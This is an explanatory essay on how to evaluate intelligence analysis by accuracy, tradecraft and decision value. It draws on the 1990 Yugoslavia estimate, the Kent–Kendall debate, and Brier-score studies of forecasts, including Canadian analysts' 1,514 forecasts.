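# How to judge intelligence analysis: accuracy, tradecraft or decision value

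## Three ways to call an intelligence estimate good

Intelligence analysts turn the information a government collects, both secretly and openly, into judgments its officials can use. In the United States, they are mostly civil servants and military officers at organizations such as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. These and several other organizations make up the intelligence community. Analysts write for policymakers, including the president, cabinet secretaries, the National Security Council staff in the White House, ambassadors and military commanders. They describe, explain and forecast, but they do not make policy and by custom do not recommend it. Since the 1940s, analysts and their critics have disagreed about how to tell whether this work has been done well.

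The intelligence community's most formal written product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). An estimate here is a judgment about something nobody knows for certain, often the future. Ford's *Estimative Intelligence* describes the NIE as the community's most authoritative analytic product, reserved for the large questions that concern the most senior officials. It is slow to make. *Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015) explains that a national intelligence officer (a senior specialist on the National Intelligence Council, which manages the process) draws up terms of reference and the agencies comment on them. An analyst then writes a draft, and representatives of every contributing agency review it together line by line. An agency that still disagrees can put its dissent in a footnote.

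### The Yugoslavia estimate of October 1990

One product of this process was *Yugoslavia Transformed* (1990), issued in the name of the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community. It is a fairly typical example. The main forecasts fill part of a single page. They are followed by two pages of "key judgments", twelve pages of discussion with maps and boxes on subjects such as Kosovo and the economic reform programme, and a one-page annex on the country's peoples. The estimate also has an epigraph from P. G. Wodehouse, in which Jeeves reports some slight friction in the Balkans.

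Marten van Heuven, the national intelligence officer for Europe, commissioned the estimate on Yugoslavia in the spring of 1990, after a conference report on Eastern Europe had mentioned a danger of civil war there. No policymaker had asked for the estimate. According to Treverton and Miles, the first draft concluded that the Yugoslavs would muddle through because collapse was such a dark prospect that they, and especially the army's officers, would not allow it. Van Heuven had just been to Belgrade and was not convinced. He gave the job to another drafter, whose final text was much gloomier, and no agency added a dissenting footnote.

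The drafters wrote that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within one year and would probably dissolve within two. They expected that economic reform would not save it and that Serbia would block the looser confederation that Slovenia and Croatia wanted. Bitter ethnic violence would accompany the break-up and continue after it. European governments would profess support for unity while accepting its end, and the United States could do little. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence eight months later, and Macedonia and Bosnia soon followed. In *The intelligence of policy*, Treverton (2010) called the prescience of these predecessors on the National Intelligence Council "awe inspiring".

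The estimate's central forecast was bold, gave dates and was right, but the drafters also made mistakes. They expected a protracted armed uprising by Albanians in Kosovo, and none came in the two years the estimate covered. They also judged full-scale war between the republics unlikely in that period, partly because Serbia would have its forces tied down in Kosovo. With Kosovo quiet, Serbia had forces to spare, and by 1992 there had been organised war in both Croatia and Bosnia. Treverton and Miles treat this as a mistake about how fast events would move. It was arguably worse, since a reader who trusted the estimate would have prepared for communal violence and not for armies. Riehle, a former US counterintelligence analyst who now teaches in London, even counts the Kosovo uprising among the things the drafters foresaw (*How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, 2025),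 while Treverton and Miles list it as the estimate's main error.

### Why it had so little effect

Treverton and Miles found that the estimate had no apparent effect on American policy. Before and after it came out, the White House held that Yugoslavia should stay together, and in Belgrade in June 1991 Secretary of State James Baker was still warning against a break-up. Some of their evidence calls for some caution because it comes from interviews they held in 2014 with officials of the time. Several officials remembered the estimate as old news, but Treverton and Miles point out that this was true by late 1991 and much less so when it came out. They use the interviews, oral histories and declassified papers to identify four reasons for the estimate's apparent lack of effect.

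The estimate's drafters had little contact with their readers, who were busy with other things. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August, and the Soviet Union was breaking up. James Dobbins, then acting assistant secretary of state for European affairs, thought the long lead time hurt because policymakers could put off dealing with a crisis that was a year away. Robert Hutchings, who handled Europe on the National Security Council staff, said the estimate would have been better if its drafters had talked to policymakers and asked what they were thinking.

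The readers were also experts. National Security Adviser Brent Scowcroft had been an air attaché in Belgrade, and Deputy Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger had been ambassador there. Treverton and Miles suggest that men who had long admired the Yugoslav arrangement did not want to hear that it was finished. Some of their own witnesses disagree. David Gompert, the senior White House official for Europe, denied that policymakers listened selectively. Robert Gates, who became Director of Central Intelligence in 1991, said that he, Scowcroft and Eagleburger knew Yugoslavia's history too well to think that outsiders could fix it. Treverton and Miles's explanation implies that the readers did not believe the analysts, whereas Gates's implies that they already agreed with them.

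The estimate also gave policymakers nothing to act on. Its drafters offered no options and dismissed the one hopeful initiative, economic reform. Gompert said that it confirmed what he already knew but left out what he needed, "some course of action the consequences of which would not be horrible". Dobbins wanted "pressure points". Hutchings would have liked the bad news to be followed by scenarios for managing the dissolution. Van Heuven thought these criticisms unfair. He said that adding such questions would probably have prevented unanimous agreement, and that it was not an estimate's job to assess what the administration's policy should be.

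The last reason is the assumptions officials brought to their reading. For decades Yugoslavia had mattered to Washington as a buffer between the blocs, and it mattered less as the Soviet threat receded. "Self-determination" had been a polite way to ask for Eastern Europe's freedom from Moscow. Policymakers were slow to see what the same principle would do inside a country where Serbs, Croats and Muslims lived in the same towns.

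A better document might not have achieved more. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney held that Yugoslavia was not strategically vital and that military intervention was not worth it. European governments had made it known that they regarded the Balkans as their problem. Some working-level officials wanted active steps to prevent the collapse, but they could not persuade their superiors.

### Accuracy, tradecraft and decision value

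Whether the Yugoslavia estimate was good depends on which of three standards one applies.

Accuracy is how closely the stated judgments match what turned out to be true. The estimate does well on this measure, though it was less accurate about Kosovo and the wars.

Tradecraft means the practices expected of an analyst, whatever the outcome: describing sources, stating uncertainty, separating evidence from assumption, weighing alternatives and arguing clearly. The US agencies' written version, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), dates from 2007, so it did not exist when the estimate was written in 1990. Riehle judges that the estimate would have scored well against most of its standards, which seems fair. The drafters distinguished what "will" happen from what "probably" will, and a box headed "An Unlikely Outcome" describes what a surviving Yugoslavia would look like, down to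 its central bank and joint general staff. The estimate is weaker on sourcing, about which the declassified text contains little, and on relevance to the reader. Under ICD 203, analysts should address implications, and earlier estimates on Yugoslavia had often included a section on US interests, but this one did not.

Decision value is the average result of a decision made with the analysis minus the average result without it. It uses averages because a sound decision can still end badly through bad luck. If an official would do the same thing whatever the analysts reported, the decision value is zero, however accurate the report, which is more or less Gompert's complaint. Hutchings's remark about managing the dissolution points to a decision that the estimate might have improved, had anyone been ready to make it. The estimate passes on accuracy and tradecraft but fails on decision value,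 because there is no sign that it improved any decision by the readers it actually had.

One might hope to settle such disputes by waiting to see what happens, and in this case that mostly works, because the drafters named their dates. Usually it works less well:

- Outcomes may come late: when British officials in 1951 reviewed 36 of their assessments of communist intentions, they could classify eight only as "not yet proved incorrect".
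- They may stay hidden, because the answer lies in a foreign government's deliberations that no outsider ever sees.
- The forecast may be so vague that no outcome could contradict it, a fault to which the same British reviewers partly confessed.
- And the warning may change the outcome, as when a country mobilises on the strength of it and the enemy calls off the attack.

Riehle gives examples of all four. They count most directly against accuracy as a standard, but they also count against decision value, because judging whether an estimate improved a choice requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

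### Influence and satisfaction are different things

People who want to know whether analysis helped often measure its influence (whether it changed what the policymaker did) or customer satisfaction (whether the policymaker liked it or called it useful). Either can be evidence of decision value, but neither is the same as decision value.

Influence can be harmful. The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was badly wrong, and it became part of the public case for war. An accurate estimate can also do harm. Warren Zimmermann, the US ambassador in Belgrade, feared that the Yugoslavia estimate would discourage American efforts to prevent the worst by making the outcome seem inevitable. If he was right, it was fortunate that the estimate had little influence.

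Influence is also hard to observe. From 1955 the CIA kept quarterly lists of the estimates that had fed into National Security Council policy papers. Riehle reports that it listed a July 1958 estimate, on reactions to American use of nuclear weapons in limited wars in the Far East, as having helped shape a policy paper dated two months earlier, in May. He infers that the CIA must have briefed the council from a draft. It may have, but an entry on such a list shows only that an estimate was available while others wrote policy. Riehle himself once sent a consumer a piece of analysis, and a few days later an operation took place directly in line with it, but nobody ever told him whether the two were connected.

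Delivering an estimate to policymakers shows even less about its value to their decisions. *Like Iraq, key intelligence before Iran strikes was ignored*, a commentary in Responsible Statecraft, discusses a recent assessment by the National Intelligence Council. According to the Washington Post, the council judged that even a large-scale assault would probably not bring down Iran's regime. The assessment went to the White House Situation Room. The commentator sees little public sign that it restrained the administration's war aims, though this is hard for outsiders to know. He usefully points out that officials could have gone ahead with the strikes and still used the judgment to narrow their goals and say what success would mean without regime change.

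Satisfaction is the easiest of these to collect, and agencies do so with feedback forms attached to their products. Riehle notes that few readers fill them in, and that those who do tend to be either the most pleased or the most annoyed. A more serious problem is that a reader may like a paper because it agrees with him. Lowenthal and Marks (2015), in *Is U.S. Intelligence Analysis as Good as It Gets?*, name accuracy and utility as the two prominent standards, and define utility as whether policymakers found the intelligence useful. By that test, the Yugoslavia estimate failed with top officials, who greeted it with disdain, as van Heuven recalled, and did better at the working level of the State Department, although its accuracy was the same for both groups.

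### No agreed purpose, no agreed test

Riehle frames the three standards as questions that agencies have asked about their products. Did the analysis meet tradecraft standards? Did the forecasts come to pass? Did the decision maker act on it? He calls the last of these the ultimate question, and uses the Yugoslavia estimate to show that an analysis can meet the first two standards and still not be acted on. He thinks none of the methods is foolproof, but an agency can learn something from each. As worded, the third question is about influence, so a paper would count as a success even if a policymaker acted on it and made things worse. Action is a natural test given his view that one purpose of analysis is to persuade readers to act, by informing them without telling them what to do.

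Riehle builds on a 2012 article by the intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin, who was more pessimistic. Marrin argued that nobody can meet an absolute standard of accuracy, because that would require omniscience. He thought a relative standard, a "batting average" of right calls to wrong ones, was no better, because nobody can establish what the average is or should be. He also saw serious limits in judging analysis by how relevant and useful policymakers find it. He concluded that there is no consensus on the best criterion because there is none on what intelligence analysis is supposed to do.

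The quarrel over the Yugoslavia estimate supports his view. Van Heuven and Hutchings agreed that the forecast was right. But Van Heuven thought his drafters had finished their work once they had told the government, clearly and in time, that Yugoslavia was about to break up, while Hutchings thought this was the first half of their job.

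## The Kent–Kendall dispute over what intelligence is for

Van Heuven and Hutchings disagreed about where an analyst's job ends, and two Yale faculty members had set out both sides in 1949. Sherman Kent, a historian, published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, which is probably still the most influential book on American intelligence analysis. Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist, reviewed it that July in the journal *World Politics*. Kent thought analysts should give officials expert, objective knowledge of the outside world, while Kendall thought they should help elected leaders change that world.

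### Kent's case for keeping a distance

Kent spent the Second World War in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA. In 1942 his unit worked around the clock on studies of North African ports and railways for the Allied invasion, and won over soldiers who had doubted that professors could be useful. After the war the State Department took over the branch and split its analysts among the regional bureaus, where they worked for the officials who made policy. Kent resigned in mid-1946 and based his book largely on these two experiences.

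*The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, an article in the CIA's journal from the early 1990s, sets out Kent's doctrine. Its author, Jack Davis, was a CIA analyst who had served under Kent. In Davis's account, Kent wanted a division of labour in which analysts would know foreign countries and officials who knew American politics would use that knowledge to make policy. Analysts would not set objectives, draft policy or run operations. They would stand behind the people who did, "with the book open at the right page", and point out facts those people were neglecting. If asked, they would also analyse alternative courses of action, without choosing one.

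Kent saw several dangers in having analysts work directly for policy officials. The officials might use them as operators or swamp them with trivial questions, and research standards might slip. He thought good administration could cure much of this but could not stop analysts from skewing their conclusions to fit a superior's wishes and fears. He worried less about declared US policy than about the "slant" or "line" of a particular office.

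Kent did not want analysts to be isolated, however. He thought intelligence that officials ignored was useless, whatever their reason, and that analysts could not serve people whose minds they did not know. Analysts needed what he called guidance, a steady sense of what officials were trying to do and what they needed to learn. He even conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close. His compromise was to keep the two organisations separate but try every available means of acquainting them with each other. *Action Memorandum* (McLaughlin, 2009) offers a new administration some "basic truths" about intelligence, starting with Kent's remark that nothing in the business matters more than this relationship.

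Kent also had high hopes for prediction. He wrote that, with enough information, analysts should be able to make "shrewd guesses" about what any country was likely to do in any circumstance. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), an essay on his career, links this confidence to postwar American universities, where many scholars expected to find laws of social behaviour much like those of physics.

### Kendall's objections

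Kendall had run the Latin American branch of the CIA and its immediate predecessor for about a year. He granted that Kent described the business well, but thought all of Kent's proposals together would improve it very little.

Kendall's best-known charge was that Kent and the intelligence chiefs of the day had a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction". Since Pearl Harbor, every surprise had embarrassed them, including the violence that broke out in Bogotá in April 1948 while Secretary of State George Marshall was attending a conference there. Kendall thought they treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine", which analysts only had to read out to the planners. He wanted them to look for the parts of a situation that the United States could influence.

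Kendall also called Kent's idea of research "crassly empirical". Kent wanted analysts to work through large numbers of documents, as historians do. Kendall wanted to recruit many of them for their training in theory, in the economist's and sociologist's sense, and to give them time to think and a telephone line to the field for current information. This fits his complaint about prediction. Documents can show what is happening in a country, but an analyst needs some theory of what causes what to judge what would happen if Washington acted differently.

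For the same reason, he objected to the ban on studying domestic affairs. He wrote that research on foreign policy had to "stop short at the 3-mile limit", then the edge of American territorial waters, even when the subject crossed it. As a result, intelligence reports never considered any American policy except the one in force.

Lastly, Kendall thought Kent's analysts would serve the wrong people. They would assist bureaucratic planners such as George Kennan at the State Department, but Kendall wanted them to reach "politically responsible laymen", apparently including the leaders of Congress, whose picture of the world shaped the largest decisions.

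Some of this was unfair to Kent. *Beacon and Warning* notes that his category of forward-looking intelligence included both what another state was likely to do and what the United States could do to change its course. He also wanted estimates of how other countries would respond to American moves. The two men therefore differed less than the image of the tape suggests. Kent's analysts would compare courses of action when an official asked them to, whereas Kendall saw finding the points open to influence as analysts' main work.

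### Two predictions about de Gaulle

Kendall explained the kind of prediction he wanted in a footnote to his review, *The Function of Intelligence* (1949). His example was Charles de Gaulle, who had resigned as head of the French government in 1946 and was now leading an opposition movement. An "absolute" prediction would be "General DeGaulle will come to power this day six months." A "contingent" prediction would list certain factors, claim that they would determine whether and when he came to power, and say how outside action could influence each one.

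Anyone can grade the absolute prediction by checking whether de Gaulle is in power six months later. If the analyst had given odds instead of a certainty, a grader could still check many such forecasts together.

The contingent prediction is much harder to grade. Suppose, to invent some figures, that analysts in 1949 had named American aid to France as one of the factors. They put the chance of de Gaulle taking power within a year at 10 per cent if the aid continued and 30 per cent if Congress cut it off. Congress continues the aid, and de Gaulle does not take power. A grader can pool the 10 per cent forecast with similar ones and check how often the predicted events happened. Nobody can check the 30 per cent forecast, because Congress never cut off the aid. That means nobody can check the difference of 20 percentage points either, which is what matters most to a senator deciding how to vote.

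Even a record of hundreds of such forecasts, some for countries that received aid and some for countries that did not, would be of limited help. Governments tend to send aid where they already expect trouble, so a simple comparison of the two groups could make useful aid look harmful.

Kendall's view therefore points towards decision value as the standard, since a contingent prediction is meant to improve someone's choice. But he does not seem to have offered a way to tell whether the list of factors was right. This is a serious gap, because an analyst could persuasively name the wrong factors for years without anyone noticing.

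Kent's view is easier to turn into a grading scheme, and he used something like one after he returned to government. He helped set up the CIA's Office of National Estimates in 1950 and directed it from 1952 to 1967. According to *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (Davis, 2002), he disliked judgments that no outcome could contradict, such as that something "may" happen. Before his staff began each year's estimate of Soviet strategic forces, he made them criticise the previous year's. He favoured stating odds, so the estimates he wanted did not much resemble Kendall's example of a flat prediction with a date.

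Kendall's other example of an absolute prediction, that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor on a given day at a given hour, weakens his argument. An American commander with that forecast could have sent the ships to sea and manned the guns, even with no influence over Japan's decision. An absolute prediction has decision value whenever its reader can prepare for the event. A contingent analysis may find very little to influence. Dobbins wanted "pressure points" in Yugoslavia, and the 1990 estimate concluded that the United States had hardly any. It could have explained why each possible pressure point would fail, which would have been more useful to him than the conclusion alone.

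Later writers have blurred the distinction. Brown (2020), in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*, takes Kendall's side but says contingent prediction is needed when an outcome depends on many interacting variables. Kendall's footnote concerns whether outsiders can influence the factors, however many there are. The weather, for example, depends on many interacting variables, but no foreign ministry can influence it.

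### A debate that hardly took place

Brown, a former intelligence officer, writes that Kent and Kendall defined a postwar "intelligence debate" and that Kent won it. Davis looked for this debate in Kent's papers and in interviews with people who had known the two men, but did not find enough evidence that it had happened. Kent's preface thanks Kendall for reading the manuscript, but the three drafts of the chapter on relations with policymakers show no major changes. Kent kept a torn-out copy of Kendall's review, on which he had mocked a reference to his experience as an intelligence "official". He seems never to have answered the review in print.

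Most of the public argument in those years was about how to organise a central agency. Supporters of the agency had a reason to play down any influence on policy, because opponents were warning that it would grow too powerful. Davis concludes that Kendall was largely alone in his views. That is convincing for Kendall's more radical proposals, such as bringing domestic politics into the analysis, but less so for his complaint about relevance. Davis's own notes mention two official reviews from the period that recommended writing reports to meet policy officials' needs, rather than reports analysts had thought up themselves.

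### From the 1950s to the 1980s

In the 1950s, practice came fairly close to what Kent had recommended. President Eisenhower held regular National Security Council meetings, and the estimates went into the briefing books, so officials had a stake in what the analysts wrote. For a time the CIA's head of analysis and the State Department's head of policy planning, who had been at law school together, drove to work together. President Kennedy worked less formally, and analysts often delivered their papers too late. Ray Cline, who led the CIA's analysts in the 1960s, compared the Eisenhower system to football, with a play for intelligence in every huddle, and the Kennedy system to basketball, where the players never stop moving. The agency's move to suburban Virginia in 1961 put analysts farther from policymakers.

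Kent now put more weight on independence than on guidance. He warned a colleague that analysts who went "downtown" would start to serve power instead of truth. In his memoirs he seemed proud of never bothering to find out where the main policymakers stood on the subject of an estimate, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier insistence on knowing their minds. His deputy, Chester Cooper, left to work for Cline largely because he disagreed with Kent about this.

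In a talk from the mid-1960s, Kent imagined that intelligence officers, granted three wishes by a good fairy, would ask to know everything, to be believed, and to influence policy for the good. He thought the order mattered because analysts who pursued influence first would come to sound like one more voice in the policy argument, and an unwelcome one. If they first tried to know and to be believed, he thought, they might gain influence by luck.

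Detachment did not make President Nixon and Henry Kissinger believe what Kent's own office told them. Donald Steury, who introduced the CIA's collection of Kent's essays, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), describes an office with a reputation for detachment that became isolated in Washington. The Nixon administration was openly hostile to it, and a reorganisation abolished it in 1973. Closer ties might not have saved it, since Nixon and Kissinger had little regard for the CIA's analysts in general.

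Kent's last thoughts were less one-sided than the three wishes suggest. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) draws on notes for lectures that Kent gave in the early 1970s. Kent told his students that a warning is complete only when the official "hears, believes, and acts", although calling colleagues to a meeting could count as acting. By that definition, the Yugoslavia estimate was not a complete warning. Kent thought analysts and officials were usually too far apart for warning to work.

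Kent thought analysts and policymakers were sometimes too close when judging an adversary's intentions, and his main example was his own worst mistake. In September 1962 his office judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba, and a month later American aircraft photographed them there. Brown blames the distance between analysts and policymakers, which he says left Kent's staff unaware of how threatening American missiles in Turkey looked to Moscow. But Kent later asked the government's four leading experts on the Soviet Union, all senior diplomats, and all four said they had believed the estimate at the time. They were much closer to policy and had made the same mistake, so closeness alone would probably not have prevented it.

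Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analytic directorate from 1982 to 1986, pushed hardest for relevance. He had served on the National Security Council staff in the 1970s. Gates's *An Opportunity Unfulfilled* (1989), which first appeared in classified form in 1980, begins with complaints from senior officials about the analysis they received. He thought the agency's analysts understood foreign governments well but knew little about how Washington made decisions. He wanted every assessment to explain what its judgments implied for American policy and, preferably, to identify a threat or opportunity facing its particular readers. To do that, he said, analysts had to be "down in the trenches with the policymakers".

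Many analysts resisted, partly because they preferred the work they had trained for. Davis was then teaching experienced analysts and their supervisors, who regularly cited Kent as a reason to keep their distance from policymakers. They were citing Kent's views from the 1960s; his 1949 book supported Gates's position on guidance. More seriously, some colleagues accused Gates at his 1991 confirmation hearings of slanting analysis himself.

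Davis, an insider who gave no counts, reported that by about 1990 analysts were writing many more memoranda at officials' request, giving more briefings, and working beside operations officers in new centres for counterterrorism and counternarcotics. But he found that analysts had not widely adopted Kendall's central recommendation, to point out what the United States could influence.

### Whether one agency can follow both doctrines

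Davis thought the two doctrines were "not mutually exclusive". He recommended "opportunities-oriented analysis", promoted by the intelligence scholar Roy Godson, in which analysts examine the factors that the United States can use to reduce threats or advance its interests. He also wanted to keep an independent body of analysts, because they can study subjects that policymakers do not yet care about, they favour none of the offices competing to influence the president, and Congress is more likely to trust them. Analysts already went on loan to policy offices for a year or two, and he saw no reason they should not go for a week or a day, provided that nobody presented their policy work as an intelligence assessment.

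Davis seems to be right about the content of a paper. A list of the factors that could bring de Gaulle to power is not a recommendation, since an official could use it either to help him or to stop him. Kent had already allowed analysts to compare courses of action, so the main change would be to let them do it without being asked.

Kent's and Kendall's views are harder to reconcile on domestic politics. An analyst would have to forecast votes in Congress to say whether American aid to France would continue. Kent left such matters to officials, while Kendall wanted them in the analysis. An agency that published odds on Senate votes would probably lose the congressional trust that Davis values.

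An analyst who has told the White House that aid will keep de Gaulle out has a stake in the aid working, so someone else should write next year's estimate of whether it did. Brown considers such worries manageable, because doctors and lawyers work closely with their clients and still give them bad news. But a patient often finds out whether the treatment worked, and a legal client learns the verdict, while an official who acts on a contingent prediction may never learn what would have happened otherwise. He therefore has more reason to want a second analyst who had no part in the advice.

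## The case for accuracy

People who favour accuracy as the standard start from the thousands of plain forecasts that analysts make about elections, coups and wars. Many of these can be checked within a year, whereas many contingent predictions are never tested. An official deciding whether to evacuate an embassy or arm an ally acts on beliefs about what will happen, and usually decides better if those beliefs are right. An agency that never compares its forecasts with events cannot tell officials how far to rely on them or know whether its analysts are improving.

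Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the American agencies themselves suffer from having no record of how accurate their forecasts are. Congress tends to hold hearings when something has gone wrong. In 2011 senators criticised the agencies for failing to foresee the Arab Spring, though few people had foreseen it and the region's own leaders had not. The agencies had no tally of their other forecasts about the Middle East to offer in reply. A good analyst who gets one big question wrong likewise has no record to point to. Without one, managers may judge analysts by how many papers they publish, or favour work that fits what the managers already think.

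Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, think agencies also learn the wrong lessons. An agency that has missed an attack can miss fewer by raising the alarm more often, but it will then raise more false alarms. When politicians complain about those, it can raise the alarm less often. Neither change makes its analysts better at telling real threats from false ones. With a record of many forecasts, managers could test whether a new method reduces both missed attacks and false alarms.

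Mandel and Barnes (2014) add in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* that regular feedback can help analysts notice habits, such as overconfidence, that are hard to see in any single case.

### How to score a forecast

Suppose an analyst gives a coup a 70 per cent chance and no coup happens. She may have judged the odds correctly and been unlucky, so a fair grader has to look at many of her forecasts together. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who was certain and wrong every time would score 1. A 70 per cent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

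An analyst cannot expect to improve this score by misstating her beliefs. If she thinks the chance is 70 per cent and writes 70 per cent, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Any other number raises it, and writing 100 per cent to sound decisive raises it to 0.30. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The "batting average" that Marrin rejected is not one, because it gives "likely" and "almost certain" the same credit when the event happens, although the second forecast was closer to the truth.

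Two skills contribute to a good Brier score. Calibration is the ability to state probabilities that match how often the predicted events occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

Suppose seven of ten events happen. An analyst who says 70 per cent every time has a Brier score of 0.21. She is perfectly calibrated, because the events she called 70 per cent likely happened 70 per cent of the time. But she has no discrimination, because her forecasts don't help a reader tell which seven events to expect. A second analyst says 90 per cent for the seven that happen and 10 per cent for the three that do not, and he scores 0.01. His discrimination is perfect, but his calibration is slightly off because everything he called 90 per cent likely happened, so he could have been more confident.

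A standard formula separates the two skills:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals the share that happened (the base rate) multiplied by the share that did not, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. To find the other two terms, the grader groups the forecasts by stated probability and calculates how often the events in each group happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate. Calibration error is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the stated probabilities. The first analyst's score is 0.21 − 0 + 0, and the second's is 0.21 − 0.21 + 0.01.

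Poor calibration is the easier fault to correct. A manager who noticed the second analyst's caution could read his 90% forecasts as closer to 100%. This kind of adjustment would not help the first analyst, whose forecasts are all the same.

### The first attempts

A British review in 1951 covered 36 assessments made since 1947 by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produced Britain's main intelligence assessments. The reviewers classified 25 as proved correct and three as incorrect, and had to leave eight unsettled. The committee was right in 89 per cent of the 28 settled cases.

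The review had some practical use. All three errors concerned China, and Riehle reports that the reviewers blamed a lack of intercepted communications and their own poor understanding of the Chinese leaders. But the total makes the committee look better than it was, because it covers only written assessments. It leaves out two of the largest surprises of the period, the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and the North Korean attack on South Korea in 1950, which the committee missed completely.

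The Korean War also worried the Americans. From 1955 to about 1962, Kent's Office of National Estimates and the other agencies wrote roughly 150 "validity studies" reviewing earlier estimates, usually after six months or a year. They judged most of the estimates broadly right, some wrong and some impossible to settle, but gave no percentages.

The reviewers also had no good way of dealing with odds. A 1956 estimate had given Algeria a somewhat better than even chance of a settlement within twelve months. No settlement came, and the reviewers counted this as the estimate's main error. If the drafters meant 55 per cent, their Brier score would have been 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. Nobody could have concluded much from that one forecast.

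Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy, wrote one of the longest of these studies in 1958, covering more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union. He found that the most important errors were political, and that most came from the analysts' reluctance to believe that anything in the Soviet bloc would change. This finding was probably more useful to the office than a percentage would have been. But Kent later admitted that he and his colleagues were relieved when the programme petered out.

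### Why Smith gave up on a batting average

Smith (1969), in *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates*, explained that he had once tried to calculate a batting average for the estimates' judgments and found it impossible. By then the agencies had produced at least 1,200 estimates, which he reckoned contained at least 25,000 judgments. He guessed that the great majority were correct, but he would not have been proud of 95 per cent, because most of the judgments were too easy. A grader could limit the count to important judgments, but people would disagree about which those were. Many judgments could never be checked.

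Smith was also unsure how to mark a forecast that something would "probably" happen. He took this to mean a chance of about 60 per cent, but did not know whether that made the forecast 60 per cent wrong if the event did not happen. Another difficulty was that readers formed an impression from the document as a whole, regardless of its individual statements. By Smith's account, the September 1962 estimate on Cuba never stated that Soviet missiles were improbable, but every reader came away thinking so.

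Some of these difficulties are smaller than Smith believed. A failed 60 per cent forecast receives a Brier penalty of 0.36, and if an office makes a hundred such forecasts, about sixty should come true. If analysts use words instead of numbers, a grader can assign each word a number. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest the midpoint of the range that each term covers on the agencies' own scale, which would make "likely" about 65 per cent. They also calculate that four people, each grading one judgment a day, would have kept up with Smith's 25,000. That assumes they worked weekends, but they could surely have graded more than one a day, or graded only a sample.

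Scoring does not help with judgments that nobody can check, or with the impression a document leaves. Smith's point about easy judgments is also serious, and it comes up again with the Canadian results.

Although Smith had declared the exercise impossible, he did a small part of it in reply to Senator Thomas Dodd, who had just accused the agencies of repeatedly underestimating Soviet weapons programmes. Smith listed the most important Soviet weapons and compared the dates the estimates had given with the dates the weapons appeared. A 1954 estimate, for instance, had expected an intercontinental missile to be ready for series production by about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest, and the first entered service in 1960. He concluded that no important new Soviet weapon had appeared without warning in fifteen or twenty years, and that when the estimated dates were wrong, they were usually too early.

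The record is respectable, but Smith compiled it only from weapons that the Soviet Union built. An office that had predicted every conceivable weapon would have done just as well on his list. To judge the estimates properly, he also needed to count the predicted weapons that never appeared.

### 1,514 Canadian forecasts

Mandel and Barnes came much closer to a full count. They used reports that fifteen analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011 in the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, the Canadian government's strategic analysis unit. In the internal versions, the analysts put numbers on their forecasts, using a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10, but readers of the finished reports saw only the words. An analyst's manager reviewed each forecast and colleagues often commented on it, so the study measured the division's work more than any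 individual's.

The reports contained 3,881 judgments. About a quarter explained past or current events, and another 15 per cent were conditional forecasts of the kind Kendall wanted. Mandel and Barnes excluded both groups, which left 2,315 unconditional forecasts. Of these, 1,943 had numerical probabilities. The rest used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to translate into numbers. Two experts from outside the division worked out what had happened, and they agreed on 90 per cent of the 50 forecasts that both checked. The outcome was unclear for about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. Removing these and a few others left 1,514 forecasts to score.

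The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074, and 94 per cent were on the right side of even odds. The analysts' discrimination accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best political experts in an earlier study by Tetlock. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. Calibration was also good, with a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

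Most of that gap came from underconfidence. The analysts' probabilities were too low for events they thought likely and too high for events they thought unlikely. They were more cautious on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this caution comes from analysts having to defend their judgments to sceptical managers and readers. They consider underconfidence a milder fault than overconfidence.

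The researchers also tried correcting the forecasts afterwards by raising the odds of each one to the power of 2.2. A 75 per cent forecast, which is odds of 3 to 1, becomes about 11 to 1, or 92 per cent. After rounding to the nearest value on the division's own scale, the new figures cut the typical gap from about 13 percentage points to under 5. However, the researchers chose the power to fit these same forecasts, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before using it. The rounding is also risky because a 90 per cent forecast becomes 100. Under another proper scoring rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, a single forecast that is certain and wrong carries an infinite penalty.

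The excluded forecasts might have been less accurate. When Mandel and Barnes included those with unclear outcomes, counting the outcomes as a quarter, a half or three-quarters true, the score rose to 0.090. When they instead included the forecasts without numbers, treating each as 50 per cent, it rose to 0.097. Both are still good scores, but the first test is fairly lenient because a forecast can score no worse than 0.25 when its outcome is marked half true.

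Similarly, *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* reports that the forecasts in ten openly available products, including the key judgments of two declassified National Intelligence Estimates, were reasonably well calibrated.

### Numbers the readers never saw

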